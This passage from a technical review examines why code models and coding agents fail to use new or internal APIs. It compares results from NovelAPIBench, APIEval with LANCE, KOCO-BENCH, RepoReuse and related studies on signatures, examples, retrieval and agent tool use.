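None of the studies below ran all four conditions, so each one locates only some of the causes.

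### How LANCE chooses signatures

The APIEval results from 2024 cover the two middle runs. Nashid and colleagues tested models with the open file alone, then with signatures that their tool, LANCE, added to the prompt. On the Java completion tasks, GPT-4 named the right function 47.4% of the time with the open file and 83.7% with LANCE.

LANCE begins by parsing every file in the project and recording each function's name, parameters, return type and comments. It also computes an embedding of each name, a list of numbers that is similar for names with similar meanings. When a programmer types `sentiment = tp.`, it does the following:

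1. It reads the import lines and finds that `tp` stands for `text_processing`.
2. It collects the signatures of that module's functions, such as `tokenize`, `translate` and `sentiment_analysis`.
3. Because the line assigns its result to a variable, it compares the variable's name with each function's name. The embedding of `sentiment` should be close to that of `sentiment_analysis`.
4. It puts the signatures in the prompt, with the best matches first.

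A request in words has no `tp.` to look up, so LANCE uses a language model to extract the name of a module or class and the operation. For "how to process payment with PaymentProcessor?", these are `PaymentProcessor` and "process payment". LANCE then finds the module or class in its index that best matches the name and ranks its functions by their similarity to the operation.

For these requests, the largest gain was in the arguments. In Java, GPT-4 supplied the right arguments 21.0% of the time with the open file and 73.2% with LANCE. The gain was probably largest here because a model can often guess a function's name from a request but can rarely guess its parameters.

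Missing knowledge therefore caused at least 36 percentage points of GPT-4's failures on Java completion. The remaining failures, 16.3% of tasks, are harder to explain without an oracle run. LANCE may have ranked the right function too low, or GPT-4 may have chosen another from the list. The search was also easy by the standards of real projects, because the import narrowed it to one module and the functions had clear names. If the line had begun `result = tp.`, the variable's name would not have helped rank them.

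### Correct specifications and wrong calls

*To See is Not to Master* adds the oracle run, in which the prompt for every task in NdonnxEval and NumbaEval contained the signature and a description of each API the task required. The table compares pass@1 when the prompt included these specifications with pass@1 when it included no API information.

| Model | NumbaEval, none | NumbaEval, specifications | NdonnxEval, none | NdonnxEval, specifications |
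|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.13% | 13.10% | 15.86% | 30.36% |
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 10.59% | 17.97% | 20.36% | 38.05% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 35.88% | 44.22% | 27.99% | 48.58% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 29.95% | 39.04% | 27.22% | 37.87% |

Every model solved fewer than half of the tasks in each benchmark. The paper shows two of the failures, both by DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B. One is the `ndonnx.multiply(x, gain)` call from the previous section, where the model didn't convert `x` first. The prompt stated the rule this call broke and described the function that does the conversion.

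The other task is to divide one array by another and put a fallback value wherever the divisor is zero. The prompt gave the signature `ndonnx.where(cond, a, b)` and explained that the function returns `a` where the condition is true and `b` elsewhere. The model wrote:

```python
quotient = ndonnx.divide(x, y)
zero_denominator = ndonnx.where(y == 0)      # error: a and b are missing
quotient = ndonnx.where(zero_denominator, fallback, quotient)
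```

The last line has the right number of arguments and would have been correct with `y == 0` in place of `zero_denominator`. The model probably wrote the faulty line from memory of NumPy, whose `where` function does accept a condition alone, instead of following the API in the prompt.

Both examples are clear failures to use an API correctly, which the paper concludes is the main bottleneck even when a model can see the APIs. The low scores are weaker evidence for this than the two examples, partly because each task needs several APIs. A model that gets each call right 89% of the time will get all seven of seven independent calls right only 44% of the time. Llama 3.1 70B scored about that on NumbaEval, where the average task needs 6.73 APIs.

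That model's small gain on NumbaEval has another explanation. With five attempts and no specifications, it solved 59.28% of the tasks, compared with 44.22% in one attempt with them. It could evidently already solve many of these tasks some of the time, so the specifications had less to add. On NdonnxEval, by contrast, they raised its pass@1 by more than 20 points.

The specifications may also have left out information the model needed. *Learning from Execution* argues that a programmer needs to know not only which API to call but also its constraints and how it works with other APIs. An example that converted an array before multiplying it would have shown both. The prompts contained no examples, so some failures that look like misuse of an API may instead come from missing knowledge that signatures don't convey.

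### How NovelAPIBench builds its tasks

NovelAPIBench tests this directly by giving a model different kinds of information about the same API. Liu and colleagues build a separate version of the benchmark for each model they study, in four stages.

To find new and changed APIs, they install two releases of each of 21 public Python libraries, the last one before December 2023 and the latest, and compare them. A function, method or class counts as new if the old release has no match for it. It counts as changed if a parameter was added, removed or renamed, or has a new default value. This gave 2,600 candidates, including every public API of two libraries that had no release before December 2023.

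**Collect information.** For each API, they put together four kinds of information:

- the signature, with the API's full name and a description of each parameter
- up to three usage examples, which a model writes from the documentation
- a description in prose of how the API works
- its source code.

GPT-5-mini usually writes an easy, a medium and a hard task for each API. The tested model is given a description and the code before a gap, and has to fill the gap. In one easy task, the model has to create an audio filter with given settings, and the missing line is a call to `kaiser_sinc_filter1d`, a new function in the diffusers library. The hard version adds a pipeline that splits long recordings into frames, filters them and joins the results.

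The model under test attempts each task three times without any information about the API. A task is kept only if all three attempts fail and GPT-5-mini can solve it when given all four kinds of information.

For Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, the main model in the study, this left 1,670 tasks. Liu and colleagues then tested the model on these tasks with twelve combinations of information. They either supplied information on the target API or used a search tool to select from information on many APIs. A task counts as solved only if the code runs and calls the target API the same way the reference solution does. The table shows pass@1 for eight of the combinations.

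| Information | Supplied directly | Retrieved by search |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8% | 0.7% |
| Name only | 20.4% | 8.1% |
| Signature | 43.0% | 25.6% |
| Description | 3.2% | 2.0% |
| Source code | 50.0% | 26.1% |
| Examples | 67.2% | 44.8% |
| Signature and examples | 69.5% | 49.4% |
| All four | 71.4% | 51.0% |

### Why examples helped most

Examples alone scored 24 points higher than the signature and came close to the score with everything provided. They helped the model both choose the right API and call it correctly. The model's answers called the target API in 88.2% of tasks with examples and 72.9% with the signature. Of the answers that called it, 76.2% passed with examples and 58.9% with the signature.

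Written documentation can help, despite the 3.2% result for descriptions alone. Adding descriptions to signatures raised the score by 3.9 points. The descriptions explain how an API works, but the one Liu and colleagues print never mentions the function's name. A model that learns how a Kaiser-windowed filter works still can't guess where to find it in the diffusers library.

Some of the advantage of examples comes from how the benchmark was made. GPT-5-mini was given the examples when it wrote the tasks, so the answers tend to resemble them. Liu and colleagues checked this by generating new examples that had not been used to write or filter the tasks. On the 1,617 tasks where this was possible, the score with examples alone fell from 67.8% to 61.0%. That was still 16.5 points higher than the score with the signature and 10.6 points higher than with the source code, so most of the advantage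 remained.

The order of usefulness changes for APIs that already existed. One function in diffusers, which computes position codes for patches of an image, used to take two arguments and now has a third, `output_type`. By default the function returns a NumPy array, but the task requires a PyTorch tensor. An example that omits `output_type` doesn't show the model that the option exists, while the signature always lists it.

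The results fit this explanation. Adding the signature to the examples raised Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's score from 61.2% to 71.4% for changed APIs, but only from 68.5% to 69.1% for new ones. Across the six models in the study, the gain was between 8 and 13 points for changed APIs and at most 6 for new ones. With the fresh examples, signatures alone beat examples alone by 8.0 points on changed APIs.

In a company's project, most changes to `process_payment` would be of this second kind. If someone adds a `currency` parameter, old calls elsewhere in the repository become misleading examples, so at least one of the test's information conditions should give the model the current signature.

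### When the search finds the right API

Search lowered the score in every condition that had information to retrieve. With all four kinds of information, the model solved 51.0% of the tasks using search, compared with 71.4% when it was given the information directly. Part of the loss came from failed retrieval. The tool picked the five best-matching passages from a pool covering between 130 and 668 APIs, and on 378 of the 1,670 tasks none of the five was about the target API. The model solved 1.9% of those 378 tasks with search, and 60.1% when it was given the right information directly.

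On the other 1,292 tasks, the search found at least one passage about the right API, but the model still solved only 65.3%, compared with 74.7% when it was given the information directly. Weighted by the number of tasks, failed searches account for about 13 of the 20.4 points lost and successful searches for about 7.

Those 7 points should not be counted as failed use. A search counts as successful if it returns any passage about the target, and passages are at most 512 words long, so the tool may have left out the passage with the example or parameter the model needed. Similar APIs in the other passages may also have distracted the model. Another run would help separate these explanations if its prompt contained the complete information on the target together with passages about other APIs. Any remaining loss would then be due to distraction or to the longer prompt.

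The search tool was basic. Its embedding model read only the first 512 tokens of each passage, which cut off the end of 81% of passages when all four kinds of information were included. A better tool would probably miss the target less often, so the 13 points reflect this tool's limits more than those of search in general.

### Six kinds of failure

Comparing runs shows how much each cause lowers performance, but not what the model did wrong. To find that out, Liu and colleagues sort each failed answer into one of six categories. The examples here are from the hotel program.

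| Category | Example |
|---|---|
| Wrong API | Calls `tp.analyze`, or searches the review for the word "great" without calling any API |
| Wrong import | Calls `process_payment` without importing it |
| Wrong syntax | Leaves a bracket open |
| Wrong parameters | Calls `pp.process_payment(payment)` |
| Wrong shape or data type | Passes a payment record with a missing field, which the function rejects |
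| Wrong logic | Calls `process_payment` correctly, then treats the true-or-false result as a receipt |

Simple rules identify syntax errors and programs that finish without calling the target. GPT-5-mini classifies most of the other failures using the code and the error message. It agreed with human annotators on about 84% of labels and was least reliable on imports and data shapes, so small differences in those categories mean little.

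The mix of failures depends on how much information about the API the model is given. With no information, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B chose the wrong API in 83.1% of tasks. Giving it only the API's name halved this to 41.9%, but failures from wrong parameters rose to 19.4%. Such an increase can be a sign of progress, because the model has to choose the right API before it can get the parameters wrong. Giving it the parameters as well cut parameter failures to 6.6%.

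The model failed 100 of 348 tasks when given all four kinds of information. Wrong APIs caused 33 of these failures, wrong logic 37, and wrong parameters only 12. Most of the trouble was in deciding to use the API and fitting it into the program.

The training on other APIs gives further evidence that these failures came from how the model used the information, since it taught the model nothing about the APIs in the test. One method, RAFT, includes documentation in the training prompts, some of it irrelevant. It raised the score with full information from 71.3% to 85.3%, but the trained model solved only 1.7% of the tasks without information. With full information, the trained model solved 69 of the 100 tasks it had failed before, including 26 of the 33 where it had chosen the wrong API, but failed 20 it had previously solved. The test prompts held the same information before and after training,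 so the model must have become better at using it.

A failure category describes a single answer, and the model may fail the same task in a different way on another attempt. Liu and colleagues sampled five answers per task and found that, among tasks with at least one failure, between 38% and 53% had more than one kind. An evaluator should categorize several answers per task before deciding what to fix.

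### Tasks chosen because a model fails them

NovelAPIBench removes every task that the model under test can solve without help. This is useful for diagnosis, because information can't make a difference to a task the model already solves, but the resulting scores don't measure the model's overall ability. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B scores only 0.8% without information because the filter had already removed the 184 of 2,329 tasks that the model solved at least once in three attempts.

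Comparing models on their own filtered sets can reverse their ranking. Suppose that, out of 100 tasks, a weak model solves 10 without documentation and 70 with it, while a strong model solves 60 and 85. Suppose also that documentation never makes either model fail a task it could already solve. The filter leaves the weak model 90 tasks, of which it solves 60 with documentation, or 67%. It leaves the strong model only 40 hard tasks, of which it solves 25, or 63%. The strong model scores lower because the filter removed the 60 tasks it could solve without documentation.

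Using the same tasks for every model removes part of this distortion. Liu and colleagues compare their six models on the 1,405 tasks that all of them failed without help, and examples beat signatures by 18 to 25 points for every model. But a ranking on those tasks still leaves out the tasks a strong model can solve without help, and adding another model would change which tasks remain. To rank models, an evaluator should use the unfiltered tasks.

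The filter can also exaggerate the benefit of information. A model with a 20% chance of solving a task will fail three attempts in a row 51% of the time, so many tasks can pass the filter by bad luck. If the model then solves some of them with documentation, part of the improvement is due to chance. To correct for this, evaluators can rerun the surviving tasks without information and measure the gain from that new score. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B scored 0.8% on the rerun, so luck explains very little of its gain. A stronger model could have much more borderline knowledge and might score well above zero.

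The last filter has the opposite bias. It kept only tasks that GPT-5-mini solved with full information, so the benchmark contains no tasks that are too hard for a model of that kind even with good documentation. This makes the oracle scores higher than they would be on an unfiltered set.

### Agents that read the source and run the code

Most of the models in these experiments are small, and all of them are old by late 2026. Size alone makes a considerable difference. On 1,476 shared NovelAPIBench tasks with all four kinds of information, the 7B version of Qwen2.5-Coder solved 71.6% and the 14B version solved 85.0%, although the 32B version did hardly better, at 85.4%. The models also wrote each answer in one go, whereas a current coding agent can open the definition, run its code and correct it.

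In the second ndonnx failure, Python's error message names the two missing arguments, so an agent that ran the code would probably fix the call on the next try. Running the code helps less with mistakes that raise no error, such as swapped arguments.

*KOCO-BENCH* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured the combined effect of reading and running. Its coding tasks come from projects built on recent software frameworks, most of them released since March 2024. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 6.1% of the tasks from the task description alone. Claude Code, running the same model with access to the project and to the framework's source, documentation and examples, solved 34.2%. On frameworks for retrieving documents, one of the four areas tested, the score rose from 0% to 62.5%. The researchers had checked the failures in that area and found that no model working alone had called the required APIs correctly.

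The 62.5% appears to come from only about eight tasks, and the average gives each area equal weight, so the overall figure is rough. Even so, the gain is too large to dismiss, and it agrees with the APIEval result that missing knowledge causes many of the failures. But Claude Code used about 620,000 tokens per task, compared with about 1,800 for the model alone.

Access to files and tools was not enough by itself. Two open-source agents running Qwen2.5-Coder-32B had the same access but scored 4.5% and 3.6%, slightly below the 5.2% the model scored alone. They often lost track of the task or repeated the same searches. Both agents did better with Claude Sonnet 4.5 but still scored well below Claude Code.

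Jiang and colleagues ran no oracle condition, so it is unclear how many of Claude Code's remaining failures came from not finding the right APIs and how many came from using them incorrectly.

### Reading an agent's record

Without an oracle run, an evaluator can still use the record of what an agent opened to sort missed calls by likely cause. *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this with RepoReuse, a benchmark of 75 series of five requests each, set in five Python libraries. The reference solutions call internal functions that the requests never name. When an agent doesn't call one of these functions, the miss suggests a search failure if the agent never read any of the function's code, and a failure to use what it found if it did.

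The best combination, DeepSeek-v4.1-flash in the OpenCode agent, called 75.7% of the library functions that the reference solutions used but read only 61.4% of them during the same request, so it must have called some without looking at their code. It may have known those from training, because the libraries are mature and public. Ma and colleagues suggest that agents also copied calls from code they had written for earlier requests. On a private project, the model would not know the functions from training, and the search failures could be more common.

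Functions that the agents wrote earlier in the series are a better test of use, since no model could have trained on them. The agents read at least 98.9% of these functions in every combination tested but called only 67.0% to 86.4%, so they sometimes wrote new code even though their search had found almost every function. The new code isn't always wrong, because a request may have more than one good solution.

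The contents of the request also affected how often Qwen3.7-plus reused its earlier functions. It reused 30.0% of them when the request didn't mention them, 29.2% when the request included their full source code, and 67.8% when it listed their names, signatures and behaviour. Only the request with the list also encouraged reuse, so these figures don't show that a short list works better than the full code. The share of tests passed was between 70% and 72% in all three cases.

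*ContextBench* (2026) finds a similar gap on 1,136 tasks from public repositories, where developers marked the code needed for each fix. Agents often opened the marked code but didn't use it in their final patch. On a subset of 500 tasks, the simplest of five agents running GPT-5 read 61% of the marked lines, and only 30% of the lines it read were marked. The more elaborate agents read no more of the marked lines, though three of them solved slightly more tasks.

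### Libraries that no model has seen

All of these repositories are public, so it is unclear how much the agents remembered. *Can Agents Design Libraries for Agents?* (Orlanski, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by having agents write new libraries, which other agents then use to write programs. The new libraries serve the same purposes as established ones, such as a popular Rust library for reading command-line options.

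Agents passed between 84.1% and 86.6% of tests with the new, unfamiliar libraries, depending on which model had written the library, which is about the same as the 85.4% they passed with the established ones. But every program could be written without a library, and agents that had none passed 86.4%. The length and complexity of the programs are better evidence that the agents used the libraries. On a simplicity scale where 100 matches an expert's program, they scored 46.3 with no library, 61.5 with the established libraries and 64.5 with the best new ones.

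The agents that wrote the new libraries copied the design of established ones in 11 of the 15 library tasks, so these libraries may have been easier to learn than a company's internal code.

The experiment also shows how an agent's search can fail. When GPT-5.6 Luna worked with the established libraries, it tended to search for function names it expected, so it missed features it didn't remember. In the hotel project, a similar search of `text_processing.py` for "analyze" would not find `sentiment_analysis`. When the prompt only asked it to use the library and write little code, Luna never opened the library in 24% of its attempts. Telling it to read the documentation made its programs simpler, but the share of tests passed stayed about the same.

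More reasoning had a larger effect on correctness. At low effort, Luna read 2 library files and passed 51.4% of tests, and at high effort it read 15 and passed 84.5%. The extra reading is only one possible explanation, since a model that reasons for longer also plans and checks its code more carefully.

Models may sometimes fail to use an API because of problems with the API itself. Orlanski and colleagues examined 810 programs that failed some tests and were longer than the expert's version. They traced the extra code mainly to features that existed in the new library but were too rigid or took too much code to use in 64% of cases, and to missing features in only 14%. Before blaming a model for ignoring `process_payment`, an evaluator should check whether the function can do what the task requires.

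These studies support the finding that API information helps a great deal but does not guarantee correct use. They provide much less evidence about which information is best for a strong agent. Examples helped more than signatures for all six NovelAPIBench models, but the largest had 32 billion parameters and none could run code. An agent that can try a call and read the error may not need an example as much.

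An evaluator can find out why an agent failed by running it on the same unseen project three times: once as usual, once with the target function's signature at the top of the prompt, and once with both the signature and a working example there. The agent keeps its tools in all three runs. If the signature alone raises the score, the agent was failing tasks because it couldn't find the function. If the score rises only when the example is added, the agent was finding the function but calling it incorrectly.
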